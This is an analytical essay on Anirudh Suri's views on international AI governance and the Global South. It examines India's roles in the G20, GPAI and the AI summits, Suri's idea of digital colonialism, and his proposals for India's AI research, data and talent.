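# Anirudh Suri on global AI governance and the Global South's voice

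## Suri's work and India's place in AI diplomacy

Anirudh Suri is a venture capitalist, author and podcast host who writes about how technology distributes power among countries. Much of his recent writing is about artificial intelligence, and some of it covers AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, agreements and institutions that direct how people build and use AI. Suri worries that a few powerful countries will write the rules for everybody. The countries most likely to have no say are in the Global South, a political grouping of developing countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. Their interests differ. India, which has a huge software industry and a program to build its own AI models, needs different things from an international agreement than Senegal does.

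India is Suri's main case, and it has had unusual access to the forums where governments discuss AI. Between December 2022 and February 2025, it held the presidency of the G20, chaired the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) and co-chaired the AI summit in Paris. None of these forums can pass binding rules, so India mostly gained influence over agendas and wording. Suri said less about this at the time than one might expect.

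### Career and writing

Suri is a nonresident scholar at Carnegie India, the New Delhi center of an American think tank, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. According to Carnegie India's profile page *Anirudh Suri*, Suri is also managing partner of India Internet Fund, a venture capital fund that invests in technology companies and operates from India and the United States. Suri previously worked at McKinsey in New York, Goldman Sachs in London and the China Institute of International Studies in Beijing. Suri also worked for the Indian government in New Delhi, though the profile doesn't list the post or dates.

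Suri's venture fund gives him an interest in some of the policies he recommends. In *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle*, Suri (2025) urged the Indian government to open its datasets to start-ups and spend more on AI research, advice that favors the kind of company venture capitalists invest in. Readers should know about this interest, though it is no reason to dismiss his advice.

Three years before that paper, Suri (2022) asked in *The Great Tech Game* whether "digital colonialism" is inevitable, that is, whether countries that own technology will make other countries dependent on them and exploit them. Suri has also written columns for the Indian Express, the Hindustan Times, the Economic Times, Moneycontrol and other outlets, and has hosted two podcasts, Carnegie India's *Interpreting India* and Suri's own *The Great Tech Game Podcast*. The feed for the second also carries a series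 made with India's IT ministry for the 2026 New Delhi summit.

Much of this output is conversation, so it is easy to mistake other people's opinions for Suri's. In October 2024, for example, the Times of India ran a piece from Suri under a headline warning India not to become a passive player in the age of AI, but the views in it were those of the economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Suri had interviewed.

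### The G20

The G20 is a forum of large economies. Its members are nineteen countries, the European Union and the African Union, which joined at the New Delhi summit in September 2023. The United States and China both belong, as do several big developing countries, including India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. The presidency passes to a different country each year. The country holding it chooses the themes, runs the preparatory meetings and hosts the leaders, who normally issue a declaration at the end. The declaration needs every member's agreement, and it is a political promise that no court or agency enforces.

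India's G20 presidency ran from December 2022 to November 2023, and its best-known result in technology concerned digital public infrastructure rather than AI. India wanted the G20 to endorse this infrastructure, meaning shared digital systems that public and private services run on, such as India's identity and payment networks. Chaudhuri (2023), in *Decoding the G20 Consensus on Digital Public Infrastructure*, recalled that seven months earlier few people had thought a consensus possible. India could point to its own instant payment system, which handled 10.58 billion transactions in August 2023 alone, according to a brief from the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore (ISAS, 2023). But the framework that G20 members welcomed was only "voluntary and suggested". They also welcomed India's plan for a global repository of such systems.

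The G20 did less on AI itself. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, described the outcome that December in PMIndia's *PM’s address at the inauguration of GPAI Summit 2023* (2023). Modi said India had proposed a framework for responsible, "human-centric" AI governance. By his account, the leaders' declaration instead reaffirmed their commitment to the G20's existing AI Principles, and members reached an understanding about the risks of using AI. The G20 had drawn those principles in 2019 from the work of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich market economies.

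Suri hosted two episodes of *Interpreting India* tied to the G20 that year. In March, *André Aranha Corrêa do Lago on Indo-Brazilian Cooperation* (Suri and Corrêa do Lago, 2023) covered climate finance, energy, technological innovation and global governance. Brazil was due to hold the G20 presidency next, and the episode notes describe the Brazil-India relationship as missing from the main G20 discussion. That is a recognizably Global South complaint, but the notes are unsigned and Suri may not have written them.

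The other episode, Interpreting India's *Emmanuel Lenain on the India-France Strategic Partnership and G20*, came out on September 14, 2023, a few days after the G20 summit in New Delhi. Lenain was the French ambassador to India. The notes list questions about the Indian Ocean, defense, trade, and cooperation on space and nuclear technology. They also include a question about how French and Indian approaches to global governance compare in a multipolar world, with climate change as the example. That is the closest any listed question comes to the issue of who makes the rules, and AI is not on the list. Questions for a guest are weak evidence of the host's views, and no statement by Suri from 2023 on the G20's AI work has come to light.

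### The Global Partnership on AI

GPAI is an intergovernmental body for cooperation on AI policy. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched it in 2020, as ThePrint (2023) reported, and India was among the founders. It supports research and applied projects but has no regulatory power. By December 2023 it had 29 members, including the United States, Japan and the European Union. The Hindu (2023) noted that China was not a member.

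All members sit on GPAI's council, and the past, present and next hosts of its annual summit share the chair. Sources differ slightly on when India led. *Access Alert* (2023), a briefing by the consultancy Access Partnership, dates India's leadership of the council from November 2023 to November 2024. *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Indian government's NeGD, lists India as lead chair for 2024.

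The summit took place in New Delhi on December 12–14, 2023. It had around 30 sessions and more than 22,000 attendees, over 15,000 of them online, according to India Education Diary's *Three-Day GPAI Summit concluded today at Bharat Mandapam!* (2023). The audience was larger than 29 delegations needed because much of the event was a public showcase, with an AI expo attached. The diplomacy took place alongside it in closed rooms.

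Before the meeting, ThePrint reported that the Indian government would try to build a consensus from the elements common to several recent texts: the G20 declaration, the G7's "Hiroshima process" on AI, American guidelines and the outcome of the British summit at Bletchley Park. Modi went further in his opening speech, calling for a global framework for the ethical use of AI, with protocols for testing and deploying high-risk or "frontier" systems, the most capable ones.

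The ministerial declaration that followed was milder and did not establish the testing protocols that Modi had asked for. A body without China could hardly have made such protocols global. Anand's *Global Partnership on AI*, a post on a research-data forum, describes members coming together to promote the responsible development and use of AI, building on the G20 declaration of three months earlier.

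The larger change came in 2024, while India was chair. The participants met again in New Delhi and agreed to bring GPAI's work into what the official report, GPAI (2024), calls an integrated partnership with the OECD. The partnership began with 44 countries on six continents and is open to others, including developing countries, that commit to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. The report presents the agreement as proof of India's leadership in global discussion of AI.

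That reading is generous, because the first 44 members were the OECD's plus GPAI's, so every newcomer at that stage came from the OECD. Its members are mostly European and mostly rich, though they include Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica, and India is not one of them. A developing country that wants to join must now accept a text that the OECD wrote. The text is broad, and the G20's developing countries had already endorsed principles based on it. Still, if India's term was meant to give poorer countries more weight in GPAI, the merger was an odd way to do that.

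In the conclusion of a long February 2025 paper about India's shortage of AI researchers, data and research money, Suri wrote that India had "already attempted" to use its term as GPAI's president to bridge the divide between the Global North and South in the development and adoption of AI. Suri added that India should continue this work and build "a strong voice for the Global South". Suri does not say there whether the attempt succeeded, and does not mention GPAI's merger with the OECD. No other written comment by Suri on India's GPAI term has surfaced.

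### The AI summits up to Paris

The AI summit series has the least structure of the three. Each intergovernmental meeting has a different main host: Britain at Bletchley Park in 2023, South Korea in Seoul in 2024, France in Paris in 2025 and India in New Delhi in 2026, with Switzerland to follow in 2027. Hindustan Times' *Unique opportunity for India to cement new global model of AI governance* (2026) notes that the summits follow no formal convention. They have no fixed membership, and the host decides whom to invite.

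The summits' results are also not binding. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) credits the summits with advancing the discussion, but describes international efforts on AI so far, including the summits, as limited, non-binding and based on principles. The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* is harsher. The institute, a critic of the big technology companies, objects that the second day has usually gone to closed talks between government and industry, with hardly any civil society groups present, and that voluntary promises can give an illusion of progress while companies carry on as before. Both criticisms should trouble governments of the Global South, because taking part in a summit is worth less than it appears if the host controls the guest list and nobody has to keep a promise.

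The Bletchley summit focused on the dangers of AI. More than 150 officials, executives and academics attended, and the more than two dozen countries present warned that AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (Atlantic Council, 2025). India took part, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior technology minister, spoke there. The main result of the Seoul summit was a set of safety commitments from AI companies. The agenda then widened from one summit to the next, moving away from the extreme risks of the most advanced systems and towards AI's effects on ordinary life (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). That shift suited India, whose officials had promoted technology as a tool of development throughout the G20 year.

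India took a larger role at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which Modi co-chaired with the French president, Emmanuel Macron. According to the Embassy of India, Paris' *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), the program opened with two "Science Days" on February 6–7, 2025, and ended with a leaders' meeting on February 10–11, where Modi gave the opening address of the plenary session. Modi called for a collective global effort on governance and standards, and said that governance was also about promoting innovation, a position KrASIA's *Modi calls for AI governance and standards at Paris AI summit* likened to that of France and the European Union.

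The themes included wider access to AI infrastructure, chiefly the chips and data centers needed to train and run AI models. The resulting statement was non-binding, but the United States and Britain still declined to sign it. But India offered to host the next summit, as ThePrint reported, and so gained a turn at setting the agenda.

Suri seems not to have commented publicly on any of the three summits. The ten most recent works on Suri's Carnegie India page run from September 2023 to November 2024, and none has a title about Bletchley, Seoul or GPAI. No column on Paris has turned up either. The page counts 48 works in all and may not be complete, so an article on the summits could exist. Suri published on other subjects in those months. In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, Suri wrote a Moneycontrol piece on OpenAI's brief dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman. A March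 2024 article in The Hindu about AI in elections came closer to governance, calling for ethical guidelines and accountability for big technology companies.

Around the time of the Paris summit, Suri was writing about India's own capacity. His cover story for the magazine *Open*, dated February 7, 2025, discussed how Indian states and companies could make the country better at technology. The Carnegie paper appeared on February 24, nearly two weeks after the summit ended, but its analysis stops at February 6, the day the Science Days began. In March, Suri was a guest on the *Interpreting India* episode "The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle", which again covered the gaps in India's AI industry.

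Suri came closest to commenting on diplomacy in this period in a November 2024 interview, after Donald Trump had won a second term as US president. In StratNews Global's *India Must Showcase Its Tech Strengths as Trump Era Looms*, Suri describes the real competition in technology as one between the United States and China, with AI as the prize. According to the article, Trump will want to know what is in it for him, so India should show what it has to offer as a partner. This advice is about bargaining with one powerful government, and it is somewhat at odds with the call, three months later, for India to speak up for the Global South.

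## Why Suri objects to rules set by a few powers

Suri's call for India to speak for the Global South rests on an argument that he does not appear to have set out in one place. A reader has to assemble it from *The Great Tech Game*, an article he wrote soon after the book came out, and some interviews. It goes roughly like this:

1. Technology now largely decides how rich and powerful a country is. Suri says this outright.
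2. A few companies and countries own most of the important technology. Suri says this too.
3. Countries that own little of it risk becoming dependent on the owners. Suri says so, but thinks they can avoid it.
4. The owners also write the rules. Two reviewers find something close to this in the book, but Suri's article and interviews hardly touch on it.
5. So the rules neglect everybody else. Suri does not state this step, but the argument needs it.

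### From ownership to digital colonialism

The book's title comes from a theory of history. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2022) summary of a talk on the book, Suri describes four "great games". In the first, societies competed to produce a farming surplus, and in the second, to control choke points in trade. The third was industry and colonialism, which gave rise to the western European powers, and the fourth is technology. In a Deccan Herald article, Suri sees traces of all four within an hour of central Delhi: wheat fields, an old pottery town, sugar factories and the offices of Gurgaon. He argues that technology is no longer one sector among many, because it is changing all the others.

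Suri argues that countries need to own technology, not merely use it. He cites a World Economic Forum report that said success in the digital economy depends on owning infrastructure, technologies, code and data, however many phones a country has. India often boasts about its number of internet users. Suri replies that India was also the largest colony, the "jewel in the crown" of the British empire, and now takes pride in being the same thing to the "tech empires". He would rather ask who can cut off a region's digital access, who owns the data and who extracts the most value. One fair objection is that many countries grew rich in the industrial era using machines that foreigners had invented. But the concentration of technology is real. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) locates advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capability primarily in the United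 States and China.

Suri uses the idea of digital colonialism to explain how this could lead to dependence. He compares the data that technology companies collect with land that colonists seized on the grounds that nobody owned it. European trading companies won monopolies, then gained economic and political control, and then took the wealth home. Suri attributes the fear of a repeat to "several countries" and to data experts, but says it is not inevitable. Many states now have more power to resist, and India is already pushing back against the big technology companies. Rivalry between those companies might lead some of them to reject extractive deals, and social movements might also take up the issue. Suri also hoped that blockchain and "web3" would support fairer ways of managing data, a hope that seems typical of 2022.

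The comparison with land is weaker than it looks, because copying data leaves the original in place. Chips are a better example, since a foreign government can withhold them. A January 2025 Carnegie Endowment article, not by Suri, reports that participants in a closed-door discussion in Bengaluru highlighted the unintended effects of American export controls on India and the wider Global South. Dependence also comes in degrees. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) looked at India and the United Arab Emirates and concluded that complete control is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend on the United States or China.

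### From ownership to rules

Carnegie's page describes Suri's book as evaluating whether new frameworks will emerge to govern relations between "technology-rich and technology-poor nations". ThePrint's launch notice, *New book provides insight on how nations need digital fair play*, adds the word "fairly" and raises the question of whether some countries will hide behind a "digital Berlin Wall", but neither description gives an answer.

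Yash Gupte of the Pune International Centre, reviewing Suri's book, reports a warning about the growing gap between nations that can set standards and laws and those that must follow laws made elsewhere. Daljeet Singh, reviewing the book for the website Samvada World in July 2025, describes a ranking of countries. "Players" such as the United States and China drive innovation and set norms, "rule-makers" such as the European Union have regulatory power, "rule-takers" use technology without influencing it, and "subjects" are dependent and have no voice.

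If Singh has the scheme right, it weakens the argument, because the European Union writes rules without being one of the players, presumably because companies want to sell to Europeans. A more accurate premise would be that either technology or a large market gives a country the power to write rules. India would then have good reason to hope for that power, while Senegal would have almost none.

Suri also leaves a gap between the companies he blames and the governments that negotiate international agreements. His objection assumes that governments write rules to suit their own companies, which is plausible, but he does not argue for it in the article.

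One reason rules set by a few powers would neglect other countries is that technology carries the values of the people who make it, and rules probably do the same. Both reviewers attribute the point about technology to Suri, while Carnegie's summary of the book talk attributes it to the panelists. Officials can neglect other countries without ill will, because they mostly write rules about the problems in front of them. For example, CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) reports that fear of an existential threat has led to calls for a slowdown, but that analysts think wider adoption of AI, and managing its consequences, is the more immediate concern for India. An agreement that dealt only with the existential threat would have some value to India, since a catastrophe would probably affect India too, but it would leave out most of what India wants.

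### Whose phrase is "digital non-alignment"?

Singh also writes that Suri makes a persuasive case for "Digital Non-Alignment", under which Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia would work together and refuse to side with either the United States or China. The phrase recalls the Non-Aligned Movement of the Cold War, which India helped found.

The phrase is probably Singh's own. It does not appear in Suri's Deccan Herald article, Carnegie's material on the book, Gupte's review or the published accounts of Suri's interviews, and Singh quotes no passage that contains it. Singh's review is also unreliable on simpler matters, since it places Suri at the London School of Economics, while his Carnegie Endowment profile lists degrees from Haverford, Wharton and the Harvard Kennedy School. Unless someone finds the phrase in the book, it is safer not to attribute it to Suri.

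Suri is closer to the idea than to the phrase. The notes to a February 2026 episode of his podcast, with Ren Ito of the Japanese company Sakana AI, include the question of how nations can achieve "strategic autonomy" in a technology world split between the United States and China, but that question is for the guest. In Suri's 2026 episode *How Local Innovations Could Drive Global AI Breakthroughs*, it is again the guest, Vilas Dhar, who talks of moving from "overdependence" to interdependence. Dhar runs a foundation that funds AI projects. When interviewers have asked Suri what India should do, he has not given a very non-aligned answer.

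### What Suri says against each power

Suri criticizes the United States in the most detail. In StratNews Global's *Trump’s Techno-Nationalism, Militarisation Of AI Will Force India To Scale Up*, an account of a November 2024 interview, he predicts that Trump's return will restrict access to new AI, intensify competition and speed up the technology's military use. He points to a "Techno-Military Industrial Complex" of newer companies such as Palantir and SpaceX, which were taking a growing share of the American defense budget. In the other StratNews Global write-up from that month, he describes two American camps. One wants to guard research closely, mainly against China, though Suri thinks the restrictions "could easily extend to Europe and India". The other, which he associates with Meta, favors releasing models openly to win users abroad.

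This complaint is about access to technology more than about who writes the rules. Suri wanted India to follow the American lead. He said it should put innovation first, form partnerships with American and European firms, and leave regulation for safety, accountability and trust until somewhat later. He also wanted India to assert itself in forums like GPAI. These recommendations are hard to reconcile, because a government that has put off its own rules has less to propose when other governments discuss theirs.

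In a later interview, reported in Sengupta's *The US-China Tech War And India's Strategic Options*, Suri said India could benefit from the US-China rivalry by doing more chip design and rare earth processing. He also defended a US-India technology initiative that skeptics had called symbolic, saying it had made "substantial progress" under the Biden administration.

There is much less on China. Sengupta's article mentions that Beijing has tightened control over rare earth minerals, but as part of a contest in which Washington does much the same. In the Deccan Herald, Suri mentions China's export of physical digital infrastructure as something India might match with software. Singh says the book discusses China's spread of surveillance and censorship tools, which would be a real criticism, but the wording is Singh's.

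There is even less evidence that Suri objects to rules set by Europe. Neither November interview includes criticism of European regulation. Europe comes up as a source of partners, as another possible victim of American restrictions, and as a place ahead of India in AI research. Suri did discuss colonial parallels and digital sovereignty with Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, in an October 2024 episode of his podcast *The Great Tech Game, with Anirudh Suri*. But the episode notes describe Schaake as worried about corporate power and wanting more regulation. Suri's advice to regulate later conflicts with the European approach, though he does not draw the contrast himself.

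### Acemoglu's separate complaint

The Carnegie profile lists Suri's conversation with Daron Acemoglu, who had just won the Nobel Prize in economics, in the Times of India on October 20, 2024, two days after another conversation in Mint. Marginal Revolution's *Acemoglu interview with Times of India* (2024) reproduces an answer from that month. The extract does not name the interviewer, but the newspaper and month match Suri's piece.

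Acemoglu says that societies must "actively steer" technology so that it makes workers more productive and supports democracy. He wants a different public story about technology, and labor unions and civil society groups strong enough to balance technology companies. He also wants new policies, including tax reforms that discourage automation, data rights for individuals and creative workers, and limits on manipulative digital advertising.

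Acemoglu and Suri both dislike concentrated power. Acemoglu's answer describes a conflict between technology companies and ordinary people, which could happen inside any country, including India, while Suri mostly describes conflict between countries. An Indian minister who followed Acemoglu's advice would start regulating now, but Suri said a month later that regulation could wait. The extract doesn't discuss international rules, so it doesn't support Suri's case on that point.

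### Who takes part in AI agreements

Membership counts offer one way to check whether a few countries write the rules. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General convened an advisory body on AI, which the UN describes as 39 people from 33 countries, serving in a personal capacity. The body's 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, counts the countries that had joined seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN, including texts from the G7, the G20 and GPAI. It found that seven countries were party to all seven initiatives and that 118, primarily in the Global South, were party to none.

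Draft slides on the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, explain the method. A country counted only if it had co-signed the relevant text, and membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough. Of the remaining 68 countries, 44 had joined one or two initiatives and 24 had joined between three and six. Nine of the 118 ranked among the top 60 AI nations, so having some AI capability did not guarantee a country a place.

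The seven countries with a full score, meaning they had signed every text in the UN's sample, were the members of the G7: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. No other country could have scored seven, because one of the texts was the G7's own. The list includes Italy but not China, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that whoever owns the technology writes the rules. The mismatch is clearer in Suri's February 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, which names four of the seven (Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom), along with India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, among countries trying to avoid "observer status" in the AI race.

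So the count supports the claim of exclusion better than it supports Suri's explanation for it. Even the claim of exclusion needs qualifying, because the sample, according to a footnote, omits UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. Every UN member could take part in the resolutions, and including them would have reduced the 118 to almost none. IISD quotes a UN press release warning that AI's effects "risk being imposed on most people" without their having a say. That may well be true of the technology, but most of the agreements in the sample were voluntary, and voluntary principles do not bind countries that haven't signed them.

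The figure is also out of date. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. By then, 91 countries and international organizations had endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit. It would therefore be wrong to say in 2026 that 118 countries are absent from the conversation, although nobody seems to have repeated the UN's count on its original terms, and attending a two-day meeting means less than co-signing a text.

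### A seat without technology to bargain with

The Geneva meeting also shows why more seats may not give poor countries more influence. They were included, but the United States, which has the most to concede, preferred to work elsewhere. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment January to March 2026* (2026) reports that the United States rejects the UN's AI panel and dialogue and relies instead on its own AI action plan and an initiative called Pax Silica. Global Network Initiative's *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* praises the dialogue for its inclusivity but criticizes "a glaring lack of clarity" about its purpose.

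On this view, India should worry less about forums and more about making things that other countries cannot do without. Bhandari (2026), in *Build, Not Buy*, another Carnegie India article, urges India to ask what the world needs, not what applications it can build on someone else's infrastructure. Suri would agree with much of this. In his advice on Trump, he assumed that Washington listens to countries with something to offer, and he thinks India is short of talent, data and research.

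The best reply is that wording lasts, as the OECD's has in the G20 and GPAI. A government could influence the OECD's text without having chips, but only if it was present during the drafting, so a late invitation is worth less. Brookings notes that France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in this year's talks among advanced economies, but the framework under discussion was for those economies.

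This reply shows that early drafters influence later agreements, but not that those agreements influence what AI companies do. If the agreements don't, India would be better off spending the diplomats' salaries on researchers.

### One voice for many countries

Even with a seat that carried real influence, the Global South would still have to decide what to say. India wants room for its own AI companies, while a country with no such companies may care more about cheap access to foreign models, or about protection from them. A Hindustan Times article published before the New Delhi summit complained that global discussions often treat the Global South as a monolith. 9DASHLINE's *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* also questions India's motives, accusing its government of settling for a place at the table and investment from Big Tech. Suri's 2025 paper is itself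 mainly about how India can become a global leader in AI. That is a reasonable ambition, but Senegal, for example, has no particular reason to share it.

In India's defense, countries that disagree about the content of a rule can still agree about how governments should make it. Nearly all of the 118 would gain from seeing drafts early, having time to study them and being able to propose changes. India could press for that without claiming that they all want the same thing. The Hindustan Times article suggested that India use its summit to show the region's diversity. This would make India a host or an advocate for better procedure, a smaller role than the "strong voice for the Global South" that Suri asked for. The smaller role is easier to defend because a country such as Senegal could attend and state its own disagreements with India.

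## What Suri wants developing countries to seek

Suri has published a detailed plan for India but no program for developing countries as a group, so readers have to infer what he would advise other developing countries. He wants India to gain influence over international rules and to acquire the means to build AI at home. Nearly all the detail in his February 2025 Carnegie paper concerns building AI at home, and the international part takes up a few paragraphs of the conclusion.

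### What Suri asks for abroad

Besides calling for a Global South voice, Suri wants India to work with "similarly placed nations" to prevent a "Second Great Divergence" between countries with AI and countries without it. Historians call the period when western Europe pulled ahead of Asia the Great Divergence. He suggests extending the approach behind India's digital public infrastructure to AI, through shared cloud computing and a global pool of data. He also wants India to work more effectively in bodies that set technical standards, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and to form a coalition around open-source standards for AI.

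These ideas are sensible but lack detail, and Suri himself says the infrastructure idea needs more research. His choice of partners is also odd for a plan to speak for the Global South. He names Europe and the Middle East for the open-source coalition, and the United States, Europe, Australia and Japan for a consensus on guardrails, but doesn't include Africa or Latin America in either group.

India's requests at the UN in 2026 can't be compared with Suri's recommendations, because no text has been found of what it asked for at the Geneva dialogue in July or at the September meeting of Global South countries. Its known positions elsewhere are close to his. A May 2026 Carnegie Endowment article describes India as consistently favoring open-source approaches, partly to reduce costs. Saurabh Garg, an Indian official, said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that the principles behind India's identity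 and payment systems had informed a working group on shared AI resources. Suri's paper contains much the same idea, though there is no evidence that the officials got it from him.

### How building AI could bring influence

Building AI at home might give a country more influence abroad in several ways. If it makes something others need, it can offer access in return for concessions. If it has plenty of AI researchers, it can send some of them to standards committees, where whoever brings a draft has an advantage. Other countries may adopt its systems, which then become a standard without any negotiation. And a government that could manage with its own models can reject a bad agreement.

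Suri doesn't say any of this explicitly. In the conclusion he recommends work on a level playing field "along with" efforts to make India more competitive, but he leaves the reader to infer how the two are connected. He comes closest when he says India must upgrade its capacity to take part in setting standards, and when he advises it to show Trump what it has to offer. Luca Belli makes the link more openly in a September 2026 Carnegie Endowment article, which treats certain capabilities as necessary for shaping the development and governance of AI.

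The inference is reasonable, but a research base takes a decade or more to build, and governments are drafting agreements now. Standards work is an exception to this delay because a few dozen engineers with travel budgets could do a lot of it. That probably also makes it the cheapest international proposal in the paper.

### The gaps Suri finds in India

In March 2024 the Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year program worth 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.3 billion). The plan covers computing, data, talent, research, capital, algorithms and applications. Suri complains that the government has in practice worked on only two of these seven areas, buying chips and, to some extent, building models for Indian languages. By February 2025 it had procured 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that AI models run on, and promised to raise the total above 18,000.

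Suri argues that India has many engineers but few advanced researchers. Its developers form the second-largest national community on the code-sharing site GitHub, yet most of its AI workforce is in what he calls the low tier, which consists of project managers and people who install other companies' tools. The best researchers leave. Suri cites a tracker by the think tank MacroPolo, which found that nearly all Indian AI researchers went abroad in 2019 but that almost 20 percent stayed by 2022. He reasonably takes this as evidence that India can retain researchers, although about four in five were still leaving.

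As remedies, Suri proposes that 25 to 30 universities train researchers and that four to six well-funded centers pay them globally competitive salaries. He also wants 25 to 30 technology companies to make training commitments similar to Microsoft's commitment to teach AI skills to 10 million people. If each company matched that number, they would train at least 250 million people in total, so he presumably doesn't mean that each should match it.

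Foreign platforms hold most of the data Indians produce online. Even Sarvam, a well-funded Indian start-up, has had to train its models partly on synthetic data. Government departments have useful records from places such as toll booths and ports, but keep them in separate systems. Suri doubts that a single state-run platform will solve these problems. He would rather have several data marketplaces, a national chief data officer, and a drive to digitize old radio, television and newspaper archives in Indian languages.

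He would also open up health and payment data, subject to consent and anonymity. This is the riskiest part of the plan, because medical records are hard to make anonymous while keeping them useful, and the paper has little on how to do it. 9DASHLINE already criticizes India's digital public infrastructure for relying too heavily on the private sector, and giving start-ups more public data would increase that reliance.

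The research figures are the most damaging:

- India spends about 0.6 percent of GDP on research and development of all kinds, against 3 to 4 percent in countries known for innovation.
- Private industry pays for 36.4 percent of that spending. The American figure is about 70 percent.
- The mission set aside 990 crore rupees for three research centers, or roughly $7 million a year each. That is less than a tenth of its budget, and computing got more than four times as much.
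- India ranked fourth in the world for AI publications in 2010–2019, but fifteenth for citations. It ranked eighth for patents, over a longer period.
- Only 16 percent of its AI papers had a foreign co-author, the lowest share among the ten leading countries.

Patents are a poor measure of quality, as Suri concedes, because they also depend on fees and courts. The citation ranking is harder to dismiss. Suri discussed a similar gap with the computer scientist Mausam in April 2026 on *AI Futures*, the podcast series made with India's IT ministry. According to the episode notes, India has 16 percent of the world's AI talent but produces about 2 percent of the research.

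Suri wants the government to push companies to spend more, especially the big IT services firms, which have the money but don't seem to be in a hurry to spend it. Lan (2026), in *Can India shake off the label of being ‘shorted by AI’?*, wrote that India's software service exports reached $221.4 billion in the last fiscal year, but that much of the growth was going to profits and shareholders. Lan was writing in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with no reason to favor India, but Lan and Suri largely agree on this point. Lan also cites Indian media reports of a new series of sovereign models, "Chariot-1".

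The government has meanwhile done very well at acquiring computing power, which Suri thought it was overemphasizing. Joshi puts the mission's stock at 38,000 GPUs by early 2026, about twice what the minister had promised a year earlier.

### After DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with American ones at a much lower reported training cost. Suri mostly treated this as confirmation of his plan. He had already published a Hindustan Times column titled "Winning the AI race with research talent" on November 3, 2024, which the notes to Carnegie Endowment's *India's AI Moment?* (2026) list among his work. The February paper gave China's emphasis on talent and research as one reason for DeepSeek's success.

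Open source is one recommendation among many in the paper, but about a week later Suri (2025) put it first in a second Hindustan Times column, *Learning from DeepSeek, honing India's AI strategy*. According to the line under the headline, India should back open-source AI because it will help Indian start-ups compete, while closed models "will deepen dependence on foreign AI systems". An editor may have written that line, but it is consistent with the paper. Suri calls the government's rush to secure chips and build its own language model "laudable", though not necessarily the most important response to DeepSeek.

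When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and adapt it to a local language. The developer can't later cut off access to that version, though it can stop releasing new ones, and users still need chips. The May 2026 Carnegie Endowment article explains that many models marketed as open-source are only "open-weight", because the developer keeps the training data, code and methods secret. R1's training data, for instance, is not public. An Indian company can build on such a model without learning how to make the next one, so Suri's approach still requires researchers.

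Suri's paper leaves out another reason for developing countries to care about AI rules, which is that the rules can affect the supply of open-source models. The European Union's AI Act exempts some open-source models from legal duties. If other countries wrote strict rules without such an exemption, developers might publish fewer models, and start-ups in India or Kenya would have fewer to build on without having had any say in the rules. The strongest argument against such exemptions is safety, since nobody can withdraw a published open model if it turns out to be dangerous.

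Cheap models could hurt India as well as help it. ISAS (2026) warns that models like DeepSeek could begin to displace low-cost services, which would erode India's advantage in IT. Suri's paper recognizes the danger of AI-induced unemployment and recommends retraining workers and using AI to make them more productive.

### Sharing compute, training and institutions with Africa

On April 28, 2026, Suri released an episode with Didier Nkurikiyimfura, director of technology and innovation at Smart Africa, an organization trying to build a single digital market across more than 50 countries. The episode notes include the question of what India–Africa collaboration on AI could look like, "from compute to skilling to institutions", but no answer attributed to either man.

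It is still worth working through what one might involve. Suppose Rwanda's health ministry wanted an assistant that could answer patients' questions in Kinyarwanda.

India could rent the ministry time on its GPUs at a subsidized price. However, Indian start-ups and universities want the same chips, and American companies supplied all of them, according to Joshi. Washington could therefore object. Renting compute from India would save Rwanda money, but Rwanda would still depend on the United States.

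Training looks easier, because India has the universities and Smart Africa already has a scholarship fund, but it conflicts with Suri's own advice. His 2025 paper recommends a visa policy to attract scientists and engineers from Africa, South Asia and other regions, so that India can "benefit from the brain drain occurring in these countries". An Indian university might train a Rwandan engineer for the ministry's project, and an Indian start-up might then hire that engineer.

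Suri could reply that these people would otherwise go to Europe or the United States, and he expects India to attract some of them. But he thinks India's loss of its own researchers should be fixed immediately, and Rwanda's government might feel the same way about losing its own. Scholarships that require graduates to work in their home countries for a few years would help, but the paper does not suggest this.

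Countries need institutions to test the assistant and decide who may see patients' data. If every African country does this separately, a tool approved in Rwanda will need separate approval in Kenya. The episode notes describe common regulation and data rules as central to spreading AI across the continent. Setting these rules is mostly a job for African governments, and India's main contribution would be its experience of running large public systems.

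Indian officials are interested in this kind of partnership too. The top civil servant in India's IT ministry and the head of Smart Africa both spoke at the conference session recorded in Digital Watch's *Building Scalable AI Through Global South Partnerships*. Sharma and Munga (2026), in *South-South AI Collaboration*, saw the New Delhi summit as a chance to try new models of cooperation.

In his April 3 episode, Vilas Dhar called for interdependence, a more general principle in which every country finds its own niche. According to the notes, he sees Sarvam as an example of how local constraints in the Global South can produce world-class work. The episode also covers moving away from a Western-centric "AI race", which is awkward for Suri because his paper is about how India can compete in one.

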